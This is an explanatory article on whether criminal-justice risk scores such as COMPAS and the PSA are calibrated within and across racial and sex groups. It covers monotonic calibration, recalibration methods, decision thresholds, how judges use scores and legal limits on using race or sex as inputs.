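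In the two-group table, a 50 per cent threshold means detaining the 3s and 4s. If the 2s and 3s swap scores, the people whose risk is above 50 per cent are those with a 2 or a 4, and no single cutoff selects only them. A court that detained people with the top two scores would still hold 100 people, but 60 of them would reoffend instead of 70. The ROC curve would have a dent, because its slope would fall from 4 to 0.67 and then rise to 1.5.

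Medical researchers have long worried about the same problem of non-concave ROC curves. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* makes a "rationality assumption" that a patient with a higher score has a higher probability of disease. In an earlier version of their paper, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) quote medical authors who called using a score with a non-concave ROC curve directly "irrational", and "unethical" when the decisions are medical.

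Risk does not always rise with the score, even when the score predicts well. Suppose reoffenders' scores follow one bell curve and non-reoffenders' scores follow another, with a higher average for reoffenders. This is the most common textbook model of an ROC curve, and Gneiting and Vogel point out that it gives a concave ROC curve only if the two bell curves are equally wide. If reoffenders' scores are more spread out, reoffenders make up a larger share of people with extremely low scores than of people with slightly higher ones.

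Curves drawn from real data usually dip in places by chance. Statisticians smooth them with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring scores whose rates are out of order and gives the merged score their average rate. If the rates are 20, 60, 40 and 80 per cent, with equal numbers of people at each score, the algorithm merges the middle two scores and leaves rates of 20, 50 and 80 per cent.

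### Repairing a score that is out of order within groups

The equivalence holds for whichever population is used to draw the ROC curve. A concave curve for everyone shows that the pooled reoffending rate rises with the score, but not that it rises within each group. With score X, the curve for everyone lies above the diagonal that represents chance, while the curves for groups A and B both lie below it.

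Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, studied how this can affect the people a score ranks. They considered hiring and similar kinds of selection, where Y = 1 means that a candidate is qualified and a high score is good for the candidate. An employer shortlists everyone above a cutoff. The score equals the pooled probability of being qualified, so the pooled curve always rises.

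In their illustration, shortlisted candidates are less likely to be qualified than rejected candidates of the same sex. Among women, 50 per cent of those shortlisted are qualified, compared with 62 per cent of those rejected. Among men, the figures are 87 and 100 per cent. When women and men are combined, the figures are 80 and 70 per cent. The cutoff seems to work overall only because about four-fifths of shortlisted candidates are men, while about four-fifths of rejected candidates are women.

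Okati and colleagues call it within-group unfairness when a candidate loses out to a member of the same group who is less likely to be qualified. They argue that this can perpetuate historical bias against minorities by keeping a group's best candidates from going forward. With a risk score, the unfairness would fall on a defendant who is labeled high-risk while a riskier defendant of the same race is not. Comparing error rates between races would not reveal this, since the unfairness is between people of the same race.

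Okati and colleagues propose requiring *within-group monotonicity*, which means that the outcome rate in each group never falls as the score rises. The rates may still differ between groups. To repair a score that fails, they merge some of its values and give everyone in a merged set the set's average rate, keeping as many distinct scores as possible. If any values may be merged, the problem is NP-hard and the result may change candidates' ranking, so they allow only neighbouring scores to merge.

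The pool-adjacent-violators method is not reliable here because putting one group's rates in order can put another's out of order. One published example, with numbers filled in, has three scores and two groups of equal size at each score. From the lowest score to the highest, the reoffending rates are 40, 20 and 80 per cent in the first group and 20, 60 and 20 per cent in the second, so the pooled rates are 30, 40 and 50 per cent. In the first group, the lower two scores are out of order. Merging them gives that group rates of 30 and 80 per cent but leaves the second with 40 and 20 per cent, and fixing this requires merging all three scores, so everyone gets the same score. Merging the top two scores instead gives rates of 40 and 50 per cent in the first group and 20 and 40 per cent in the second, which puts both groups in order and keeps two distinct scores.

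The algorithm that Okati and colleagues propose avoids this problem by building solutions up from the bottom of the scale. For every run of neighbouring scores that could form the top set so far, it searches the best solutions already found for the scores below. Among those whose own top set doesn't have a higher rate than the new one in any group, it keeps the solution with the most distinct scores. The running time grows with the cube of the number of scores, so the method is practical for scales of ordinary length. A user can also allow violations up to a small chosen size, which preserves more of the original scores. The repair uses group membership to decide which scores to merge, but the repaired score can be applied without knowing a candidate's group.

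Okati and colleagues tested the method on US Census survey data covering about 3.2 million people. A logistic regression predicted whether each person had a job, which stood in for being qualified. With 15 distinct scores, more than 30 per cent of people who were not US citizens had a score that could expose them to within-group unfairness, compared with close to zero per cent of people born in the United States. The overall probability of exposure rose with the number of distinct scores, from below 5 per cent with 10 or fewer to above 12 per cent with 40.

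Some of these reversals are probably noise. The smallest citizenship and racial groups each made up about 1 per cent of the population, or roughly 500 of the 50,000 people whose data Okati and colleagues used to estimate rates. Spread over 40 scores, that is about a dozen people per score, so the rates will often be out of order by chance. Chance alone would also leave minorities more exposed to reversals, especially on finer scales. The repair may still be useful, since an agency with the same data could not tell which reversals were real either.

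The repair makes predictions coarser. In one example with groups defined by citizenship, it reduced 15 distinct scores to 9. Coarser scores are worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, so the employer needs a longer shortlist to find the same number of qualified people. In simulations that looked for five qualified people in pools of 100, the shortlists grew only slightly. Okati and colleagues see the longer shortlists as moving the burden of a poor classifier from the applicants to the employer, who has to hold more interviews. The argument is weaker for criminal justice, because if a court needs a longer high-risk list to include the same number of future reoffenders, the defendants added to the list bear much of the burden.

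Merging scores until they are group-calibrated would lose even more of the distinctions between scores, and it is sometimes impossible. Okati and colleagues prove that if two groups have equal numbers of people at every score and one group has the lower rate at every score, no merging of neighbouring scores can make the rates match, even if both groups are already in the right order. Most of their experiments had no exact solution, so they used approximate ones, which had fewer distinct scores than the solutions that only put each group in order.

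## How the two conditions differ from well-calibration

A COMPAS score of 7 can carry the same risk for Black and white defendants, and a higher risk than a 6, while a judge still has no idea whether that risk is 40 or 60 per cent. Group calibration and monotonic calibration leave this open. Well-calibration settles it by making the score itself the reoffending rate. A score between 0 and 1 is well-calibrated if, for every value s,

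P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Of the people who score 0.4, for example, 40 per cent reoffend. The score is well-calibrated *within groups* if the same is true in each group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

### Origins in weather forecasting

The term "well-calibrated" comes from the assessment of forecasters. American meteorologists were already announcing probabilities of rain when Dawid discussed the idea in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). To check such forecasts, one takes all the days with a forecast of about 30 per cent, finds the proportion that were wet, and does the same for every other forecast probability. Plotting these proportions against the forecast probabilities gives the forecaster's calibration curve. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal, and Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters come close to it.

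A well-calibrated forecast can be uninformative. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well-calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, 100 of the 200 people in the two-group table reoffend, so giving everyone a score of 0.5 is well-calibrated overall. It is not well-calibrated within each group, because the groups' base rates differ.

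Dawid proved that forecasters who follow the laws of probability must expect to be well-calibrated over all days and over any subset of days they could have picked out before knowing the weather. Real forecasts are often miscalibrated on such subsets. If it rains on 30 per cent of days but on 60 per cent of days that follow a wet one, a constant forecast of 30 per cent is correct on average but far too low after rain. Racial groups are subsets of this kind, since a defendant's race is known before the outcome. However, Dawid's result does not guarantee that a formula that ignores race will be calibrated within each racial group, because it covers only subsets chosen with information that the forecaster has and uses.

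### Which conditions imply which

The table gives six small cases, each with two scores. Groups A and B have equal numbers of people at each score, except in the last row.

| Scores | Reoffending rates in A | Reoffending rates in B | Well-calibrated overall | Well-calibrated within groups | Group-calibrated | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 | 40%, 80% | 40%, 80% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
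| 4, 8 | 40%, 80% | 40%, 80% | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4, 8 | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 50%, 90% | 30%, 70% | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4, 8 | 50%, 90% | 30%, 70% | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.23, 0.37 | 50%, 40% | 20%, 10% | yes | no | no | pooled only |

Decile scores can be group-calibrated and monotonic, but they cannot be well-calibrated, because deciles such as 4 and 8 are not probabilities. A score can also be well-calibrated overall but inaccurate for both groups. If equal numbers of people in groups A and B have a score of 0.4, and 50 per cent of those in A and 30 per cent of those in B reoffend, the overall rate of 40 per cent matches the score, but the score is too low for A and too high for B.

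The last row is score X from the discussion of Simpson's paradox, with its two values renamed 0.23 and 0.37 to match the pooled rates. This makes it well-calibrated overall, but in each group the people with the higher score still reoffend at a lower rate. Overall well-calibration guarantees monotonic calibration only in the pooled population, where a higher score must have a higher rate because the rate equals the score.

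A score is well-calibrated within groups exactly when it is well-calibrated overall and satisfies group calibration. When groups share a calibration curve, the pooled curve matches it, so if any of these curves is the diagonal, they all are. Well-calibration within groups therefore implies group calibration and, with one exception, monotonic calibration. If two groups have the same base rate and everyone's score is that rate, the score is well-calibrated within groups but fails Camp's definition of monotonic calibration, which excludes constant curves.

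Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained a logistic regression on German credit data, where Y = 1 means good credit. They rounded its scores to the nearest tenth and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. At a score of 0.7, 70 per cent of each group had good credit. At 0.1, 100 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women did, so the model failed both group calibration and well-calibration at that score. It also failed monotonic calibration among men, whose rate of good credit fell from 100 per cent at 0.1 to 30 per cent at 0.2. The lowest scores probably included very few men, so this may be noise.

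### Recalibrating a score

Anyone who knows the calibration curve can make a score well-calibrated by replacing each score with the reoffending rate of the people who received it. Dawid traces this suggestion to the statistician David Cox in 1958. For example, if it rains on 20 per cent of the days when a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, a forecast of 30 per cent can be read as 20 per cent.

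The new score is T = c(S), where c is the pooled curve. T is always well-calibrated overall. People with T = t may have had different original scores, but each of those scores had a reoffending rate of t, because c maps each score to its reoffending rate. The rate among everyone with T = t is an average of these equal rates, so P(Y = 1 | T = t) = t.

Wang and colleagues rely on this in a footnote, where they acknowledge that well-calibration is the standard meaning of calibration in statistics. They explain that they test monotonic calibration instead because any monotonically calibrated score can be transformed into a well-calibrated one. This is true, but the argument above doesn't depend on monotonicity, so any score can be transformed this way, including one that ranks everyone backwards. If the people in the two-group table have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and reoffend at rates of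 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, recalibration turns 0.8 into 0.2, 0.6 into 0.4, and so on, so that higher scores now correspond to higher rates of reoffending.

Monotonicity adds the requirement that c rise with every step of the score, so a county could recalibrate its tool and people with different scores would still have different scores, in the same order. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a slightly more general result: if a transformation never reverses the order, every cutoff on the new score selects the same people as some cutoff on the old one. The AUC is also unchanged, apart from the effect of any new ties.

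If the calibration curve dips, the toolmaker has to choose between fully recalibrating the scores and preserving their order. Suppose equal numbers of people score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their reoffending rates are 20, 60, 40 and 80 per cent. Full recalibration moves people who scored 0.4 above people who scored 0.6. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm instead keeps the order and merges the middle two scores at 0.5. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study this choice for language models' confidence scores in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, but their result applies to any score. They show that the best order-preserving transformation is still well-calibrated, but that merging scores with different rates loses some accuracy.

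In this example, merging produces scores that are only slightly less accurate than full recalibration does. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where lower is better. This is 0.22 for the original scores, 0.205 after merging and 0.20 after full recalibration.

Recalibration cannot repair everything that is wrong with a score. If r(X) is a person's true risk given all the facts available about them, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the average squared error into three parts:

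E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − c(S))²] + E[(c(S) − r(X))²] + E[r(X)(1 − r(X))].

The term with S − c(S) measures miscalibration, and full recalibration reduces it to zero. The term with c(S) − r(X) measures what was lost when the toolmaker compressed the facts into a score, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains even with all the facts. Giving everyone in the two-group table a 0.5 produces an error of 0.25 with no miscalibration. The scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in the right order, are equally well-calibrated and have an error of 0.20. No transformation of the constant score can reduce its error to 0.20, because nobody can recover four levels of risk from a single number.

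A toolmaker must estimate c from data, preferably from people whose records were not used to build the score. The estimate also depends on the place and on the definition of reoffending. If half of the rearrests at every score in both groups of the two-group table led to a conviction, counting only convictions would change the rates from 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent to 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The score would still be group-calibrated and monotonically calibrated, but a toolmaker who had recalibrated it to predict rearrest would have to recalibrate it again to predict conviction.

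### When one transformation works for every group

Recalibrating with the pooled curve guarantees well-calibration only for all groups combined. For example, the low and high COMPAS labels in ProPublica's data can be treated as a score with two values. Among Black and white defendants combined, 32 per cent of those labelled low and 62 per cent of those labelled high were rearrested, so the recalibrated scores are 0.32 and 0.62. Compared with each race's own rearrest rates, these scores are about three percentage points too low for Black defendants labelled low and about three points too high for white defendants with either label.

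These gaps are the label's failure of group calibration, and recalibration has carried them over intact. Consider a one-to-one relabelling f that ignores group membership. Because it leaves each group's rates unchanged, f(S) is well-calibrated within groups only if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = f(s)

for every group g. The right-hand side does not depend on g, so the left-hand side cannot either, which means that S must already have been group-calibrated. In the other direction, if S is group-calibrated, replacing each score with its shared rate c(s) makes it well-calibrated within every group. A single group-blind, one-to-one transformation can therefore do the job only if the score is group-calibrated. Group calibration is what remains of well-calibration within groups once we stop caring what the scores are called.

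The condition that f keeps scores distinct matters because merging scores can hide a difference between groups. Suppose people who score 1 reoffend at a rate of 30 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B, while those who score 2 reoffend at 70 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, with equal numbers at each score. The score is far from group-calibrated, but if f maps both scores to 0.5, the result is well-calibrated in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also give everyone the same score when two groups have equal base rates, and concede that this is "not a particularly informative risk assignment".

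A toolmaker willing to use group membership can also recalibrate each group with its own curve. This always produces well-calibration within groups. For the COMPAS label, it would turn "low" into 0.35 for a Black defendant and 0.29 for a white one. The numbers would be accurate, but two defendants who gave identical answers to the questionnaire would get different scores because of their race.

Benger and Ligett applied a group-blind method to the COMPAS deciles. The method assumes that scores are well-calibrated within groups, so its results for Broward County are only as reliable as the approximation that COMPAS deciles are group-calibrated.

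### Conflicting names in the literature

Different papers use the same terms for different conditions. Chouldechova uses "well-calibrated" to mean group-calibrated, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still follows that usage. Benger and Ligett formally define "group-calibrated" to require that the rate equal the score in every group, but their introduction also uses "group-calibration" as another name for sufficiency, the weaker condition.

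Kleinberg and colleagues define "calibration within groups" as well-calibration within groups. They then offer "another way of stating" it, that the chance of a positive outcome at a given score does not depend on group, but this describes only group calibration. They also write that critics of ProPublica had established that COMPAS satisfies their condition. No decile score could satisfy the condition as literally defined, and Flores and colleagues had tested whether the deciles predicted equally for both races. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a similar name, "miscalibration within groups", for differences in outcomes between groups at the same score.

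Other papers try to distinguish the conditions. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* uses "sufficiency" for equal rates to avoid confusion with rates that equal the score. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, use "between-group calibration", but their list of synonyms mistakenly pairs calibration with "equalized odds", a name for equal error rates, and equal error rates with "well-calibration". A 2019 survey, *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives predictive parity as another name for calibration in a footnote, although a score with more than two values can satisfy one without the other.

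| Work | Name for equal rates across groups | Name for rates equal to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova | well-calibrated | – |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | – | calibration within groups |
| Verma and Rubin | test-fairness, calibration | well-calibration (in each group) |
| Wang and colleagues | group calibration | well-calibrated (overall) |
| Camp | calibrated | well-calibrated (in each group) |
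| Benger and Ligett | sufficiency | calibrated (overall), group-calibrated (in each group) |

A paper's equation identifies the condition more reliably than the name it uses. If the equation ends in "= s", the condition is well-calibration, or well-calibration within groups if G also appears. If the equation only sets one group's rate equal to another's, the condition is group calibration.

When a paper gives no equation, the score's scale usually indicates which condition is meant. COMPAS deciles and PSA points are not probabilities, so unless someone has first converted them, calling them "well-calibrated" can only mean that people with the same score reoffend at equal rates across groups, or perhaps that the rates rise with the score. In a graph, a test of well-calibration compares each curve with the diagonal, while a test of group calibration compares the groups' curves with one another.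 The distinction matters when applying an impossibility theorem because some of the proofs assume that the score is a probability.

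## Why judges and tool designers want scores with these properties

Wang and colleagues justify testing for both properties by saying that human decision-makers expect risk scores to have them. They cite Chouldechova, who did not survey judges or run an experiment on what they expect. Chouldechova notes that researchers in educational and psychological testing widely accept group calibration as a standard of fairness, which is evidence about the people who design tests. Chouldechova does not discuss monotonic calibration beyond setting the convention that higher scores mean higher assessed risk.

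The evidence for monotonic calibration is better, though it does not come from judges. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 Americans on tasks such as spotting sarcasm in a text or naming the city in a photograph. Participants stated their confidence, saw a classifier's confidence, and then revised their own. The higher the classifier's confidence, the more they moved towards it, whatever they had thought at first. This happened in all four tasks, although in three the true rate did not rise steadily with the classifier's confidence. People seem to assume that a higher number means a higher chance, and to act on this even when it is false. The analysis did not compare demographic groups, so it does not show whether users also expect group calibration.

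The argument that judges should want both properties comes from decision theory. It doesn't depend on what judges expect from scores or whether they have ever thought about calibration.

### From two costs to one cutoff

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, start with the costs of two mistakes. Applied to detention, releasing someone who reoffends costs 1, detaining someone who would not have reoffended costs k, and a correct decision costs nothing. If a person reoffends with probability p, releasing them has an expected loss of p and detaining them has an expected loss of k(1 − p). Detention is the better choice when

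p ≥ k / (k + 1).

This is the same rule as the cost-benefit threshold d/b that Corbett-Davies and Goel derived, with d = k and b = k + 1.

For a numerical case, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 makes k equal to 1/2.6, or about 0.385, and puts the cutoff at a risk of 27.8 per cent. A ratio of 15 puts it at 6.25 per cent. In the two-group table, the expected losses per person are:

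| Score | Risk | Loss if released | Loss if detained (ratio 2.6) | Loss if detained (ratio 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If a court considers a missed reoffender 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful detention, it should release people who score 1 and detain everyone else. If the ratio is 15, it should detain everyone, and the score makes no difference. A court that considered wrongful detention three times as bad as a missed reoffender would have a cutoff of 75 per cent and detain only people who score 4. The same score supports very different policies, and choosing between them requires a value judgement that no calibration test can settle.

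Reich and Vijaykumar assume that the score is a probability and is well-calibrated within groups, but their argument also works for scores of 1 to 4 that are only group-calibrated and monotonic. Under group calibration, people who score 2 have the same risk in groups A and B, so the best decision is the same for both. Under monotonic calibration, if the risk at one score is above the court's threshold, so is the risk at every higher score, so the court should detain everyone at or above some score. When both conditions hold, the court can apply its rule to everybody with a single cutoff score.

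The court still has to find the cutoff, but it needs to know only part of the calibration curve to do so. At a ratio of 2.6, it is enough to know that the 2s are above 27.8 per cent and the 1s are below.

Each group may need its own cutoff if the scores lack group calibration. Without monotonic calibration, the best rule may be to detain people with a middling score and release some people with a higher one.

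Well-calibration within groups lets the judge read the probability directly off the score, which matters most when the stakes vary from case to case. Detaining the only carer of a small child does more harm than detaining most people, so a judge might use a larger k for that defendant and require a higher risk. The judge can compare a well-calibrated score directly with the new threshold, but would need a table of reoffending rates to know how far to move a cutoff based on COMPAS deciles. Group calibration and monotonic calibration are enough for a fixed policy worked out in advance, but a judge who weighs each case separately needs the probabilities.

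Tool designers have another reason to want the two weaker conditions, because they seldom know what value of k users will choose. The PSA's designers, for example, let local officials decide which release conditions go with which scores. If the score is group-calibrated and monotonic, then for any k a county chooses, some single cutoff will be best.

A cutoff of this kind is the best rule that uses the score alone, and a better score would allow better decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel also favour a single threshold for everyone, but they want to apply it to the most accurate available estimate of each person's risk. Such estimates are usually calibrated, which they regard as "largely incidental" to the policy's appeal.

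### The incentive to look at race

If equal scores mean different risks in different groups, a judge who knows this can make better predictions by considering group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the decision-maker then has "a clear incentive to treat them differently". In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) apply the point to courts and call it highly undesirable that a tool could give judges a reason to consider race.

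Among defendants with a low COMPAS label in ProPublica's data, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. Suppose a judge thinks that missing a reoffender is twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold for detention 33 per cent. To minimise expected loss using only the label and race, the judge would detain Black defendants with a low label and release white defendants with the same label.

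The incentive depends on where the threshold falls. If the judge considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, everyone with a low label should go free, and race makes no difference. A failure of group calibration therefore affects a yes-or-no decision only if the threshold lies between the groups' rates, but any gap could affect a graded decision, such as the amount of bail or the level of supervision.

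Kleinberg et al. and Pleiss et al. make this argument for scores that are well-calibrated within groups, but group calibration is enough. If a score of 0.3 meant a 40 per cent risk for defendants of every race, a judge might rightly distrust the number but would have no reason to ask about the defendant's race.

Group calibration by race removes a judge's rational incentive to treat equal scores differently by race, but as Pleiss and colleagues note, users may still do so because of their own biases. It also removes that incentive only if the judge knows nothing relevant besides the score. For example, a score can be group-calibrated by race across all defendants but not among those under 25, and a judge who sees a defendant's age would then have a reason to consider race again.

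### How judges use scores in practice

The single-cutoff argument makes three doubtful assumptions: that judges know where the curve crosses their threshold, that they follow the cutoff, and that they care only about the two kinds of mistake.

Wisconsin let judges use COMPAS at sentencing without knowing its calibration curve for the state. In *State v. Loomis* (2016; republished by California Courts, 2024), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that nobody had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population. It allowed judges to consider the scores as one factor among others, but required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to disclose this. The report also had to warn that the company kept its formula secret, that some studies had raised questions about the treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. A judge might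 reasonably trust the order of the scores but could not work out which score corresponds to a 28 per cent risk.

The court did not want judges to follow the scores mechanically either. The *Loomis* opinion quotes guidance from the state's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with a computed assessment in about 10 per cent of cases. Judges elsewhere seem to disagree more often. In one study covered by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time.

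In Virginia, judges changed their sentencing when they got a risk tool but later relied on it less, according to a study discussed in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). The judges considered the defendant's age, gender and race as well as the risk of reoffending. Following the tool strictly would have had drawbacks, including longer sentences for young defendants relative to others. If judges think young people deserve leniency, they are pursuing an aim that the two-cost model leaves out, and their departures from the tool are not necessarily mistakes about risk.

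Some departures from the algorithm's recommendations also improve the predictions. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges in which a subset did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict pretrial misconduct particularly well. With so few judges this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that some judges are better at picking out the useful information in a case file.

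Even if every judge treats equal scores alike, defendants with equal scores may be treated differently across a state. In Kentucky, the gap in pretrial release between white and Black defendants seemed to grow after judges began using the PSA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences between counties, since white and Black defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. Group calibration cannot prevent this, because it constrains what a score means but not the cutoff each county chooses.

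A score can also narrow racial gaps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection workers either did or did not see an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to investigate a family. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One possible explanation is that workers rely more on stereotypes when they have no outside benchmark. The estimates are imprecise because the sample included only 170 Black children.

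### When judges have information of their own

Judges usually know things about a case that the tool's formula leaves out. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a Utah trial that randomly selected the cases in which judges saw the PSA when making the first decision after an arrest. In every case, judges could read the charges and the police affidavit and search online for the defendant's criminal history. The PSA does not account for how an affidavit describes the alleged offence, so a judge may reasonably combine the score with an impression of the case.

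This can undo the benefit of monotonic calibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that even with a perfectly calibrated score, a user with other information may be unable to make the best decisions while giving higher scores more weight. In this invented example, a judge forms a first impression of 200 defendants before seeing their scores:

| Judge's impression | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
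|---|---|---|
| Low concern | 24 of 80 reoffend (30%) | 4 of 20 reoffend (20%) |
| High concern | 16 of 20 reoffend (80%) | 56 of 80 reoffend (70%) |
| Everyone | 40 of 100 reoffend (40%) | 60 of 100 reoffend (60%) |

The score is well-calibrated, and the judge's impression is also informative, since 28 per cent of the low-concern defendants reoffend, compared with 72 per cent of the others. But among defendants who gave the judge the same impression, those with higher scores are less likely to reoffend. If the threshold for detention is a 25 per cent risk, the judge should detain the low-concern defendants who score 0.4 and release those who score 0.6. A judge who treats a higher score as a reason for caution will never do so. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with defendants grouped by the judge's impression instead of by race.

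Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score *aligned* with its user if the risk never falls when the score and the user's own confidence both rise or stay the same. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show that the best rule for such a score is a separate cutoff for each level of the user's confidence. A judge who was already worried about a defendant would use a lower cutoff than one who was not.

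Alignment also makes the best rule easier to learn from experience. Without it, a user's total loss while learning grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the number of possible scores. With perfect alignment, Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose guaranteed limit on that loss doesn't depend on the number of scores. The result assumes that users find out what would have happened under either decision, but courts cannot observe whether a person in jail would have reoffended if released.

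Experiments suggest that alignment helps people make better use of advice. In the 2023 data, people with the classifier's advice did better than people without it in all four tasks. They did better than the classifier only when identifying cities, the task in which the true rates came closest to rising steadily with the classifier's confidence. This comparison is weak evidence because the tasks also differed in other ways.

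Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a more controlled test with 703 people playing an online card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI model's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI model was equally well-calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

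In a fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI model's confidence to make it more accurate at each level of the players' own confidence. This improved the players' final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. To do the same, a court would have to record each judge's impression before showing the score, and gather enough outcomes to recalibrate the score for each kind of impression. Card players with small cash bonuses are also very different from judges, so the experiment is better evidence for the general mechanism than for how much courts would gain.

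### Sex and race as inputs

A designer may need to use group membership in the formula to make a score group-calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of violent crime. Women tend to commit it less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex can overstate women's risk and encourage harsher decisions against them. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific tools for this reason.

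Eric Loomis argued that COMPAS's use of gender violated his right to due process. The state replied that a gender-neutral tool would be inaccurate for both men and women, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed. It held that if including gender makes the tool more accurate, its inclusion serves both defendants and institutions and has no discriminatory purpose.

The ruling is narrow, partly because Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that most directly addresses treating people differently by sex. The opinion mentions *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down different minimum ages for men and women to buy weak beer, even though the state had statistics to justify them. The Wisconsin court also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge actually relied on gender.

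Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said gender counted as a risk factor. The state said everyone took the same assessment and was then compared with a reference group of the same sex. These methods can have opposite effects on group calibration. If women tend to have lower raw scores, comparing them only with other women gives a woman a higher decile than a man with the same raw score. A score of 7 would then mean a lower risk for a woman than for a man, and in Broward County women do reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score. The court accepted the use of gender because it improved accuracy, but did not establish that COMPAS's way of using it improved accuracy.

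Race is legally harder to use than sex as an input to a risk score. American courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications by government, so the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored policy. They apply a less demanding standard to sex. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reports a consensus against using race as an input but disagreement among jurisdictions about sex. Wisconsin and Pennsylvania have accepted sex as an input, and New Jersey has not. Blane (2025) notes in *Examining Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo Through the Students for Fair Admissions* that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions further narrowed the room for using race.

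Some legal scholars think designers have more freedom than they assume. Meyn argues in the *William & Mary Law Review* that race-conscious risk tools can survive strict scrutiny. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, in the *California Law Review*, argues that courts should first ask whether a particular use of race counts as discrimination at all, since not every race-conscious effort to reduce bias triggers heightened scrutiny. On this view, a designer who used race only to check a formula for bias would probably be in a stronger legal position than one whose formula gave otherwise identical defendants different scores because of their race.

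Based on ProPublica's counts, recalibrating scores separately for each race would raise Black defendants' scores. Sex-specific scoring, by contrast, usually helps women, who would otherwise get scores that are too high. A designer who recalibrated by race would have to defend giving Black defendants higher scores because of their race, and an argument for race-conscious remedies doesn't obviously justify that.

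## Do the risk tools in use meet the two conditions?

A toolmaker's reasons for adjusting scores by race or sex depend on how far the existing scores depart from group calibration. Researchers have checked several tools that American courts and prisons use, and in most of them the reoffending rate rises with the score, at least up to the scores that few people receive. The results on group calibration are more mixed. COMPAS comes close to it for Black and white defendants but not for men and women, and the tool used in federal prisons is not calibrated by race.

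### How researchers check a score

The basic check is a bar chart. For each score, the researcher works out the share of each group that reoffended and adds a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If n people have a score and a share p of them reoffended, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

When half of 100 people reoffend, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reoffending rate runs from 40 to 60 per cent. With 1,000 people, it runs from 47 to 53 per cent. The researcher then compares the intervals between groups and from one score to the next.

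Splitting even a large sample by race and score leaves few people in each group. In ProPublica's counts, 854 white defendants scored between 5 and 10, an average of 142 per score, compared with 362 Black defendants per score. If about 60 per cent of the defendants at a given score reoffend, the racial gap there has to be nearly 10 percentage points before it can be distinguished from chance.

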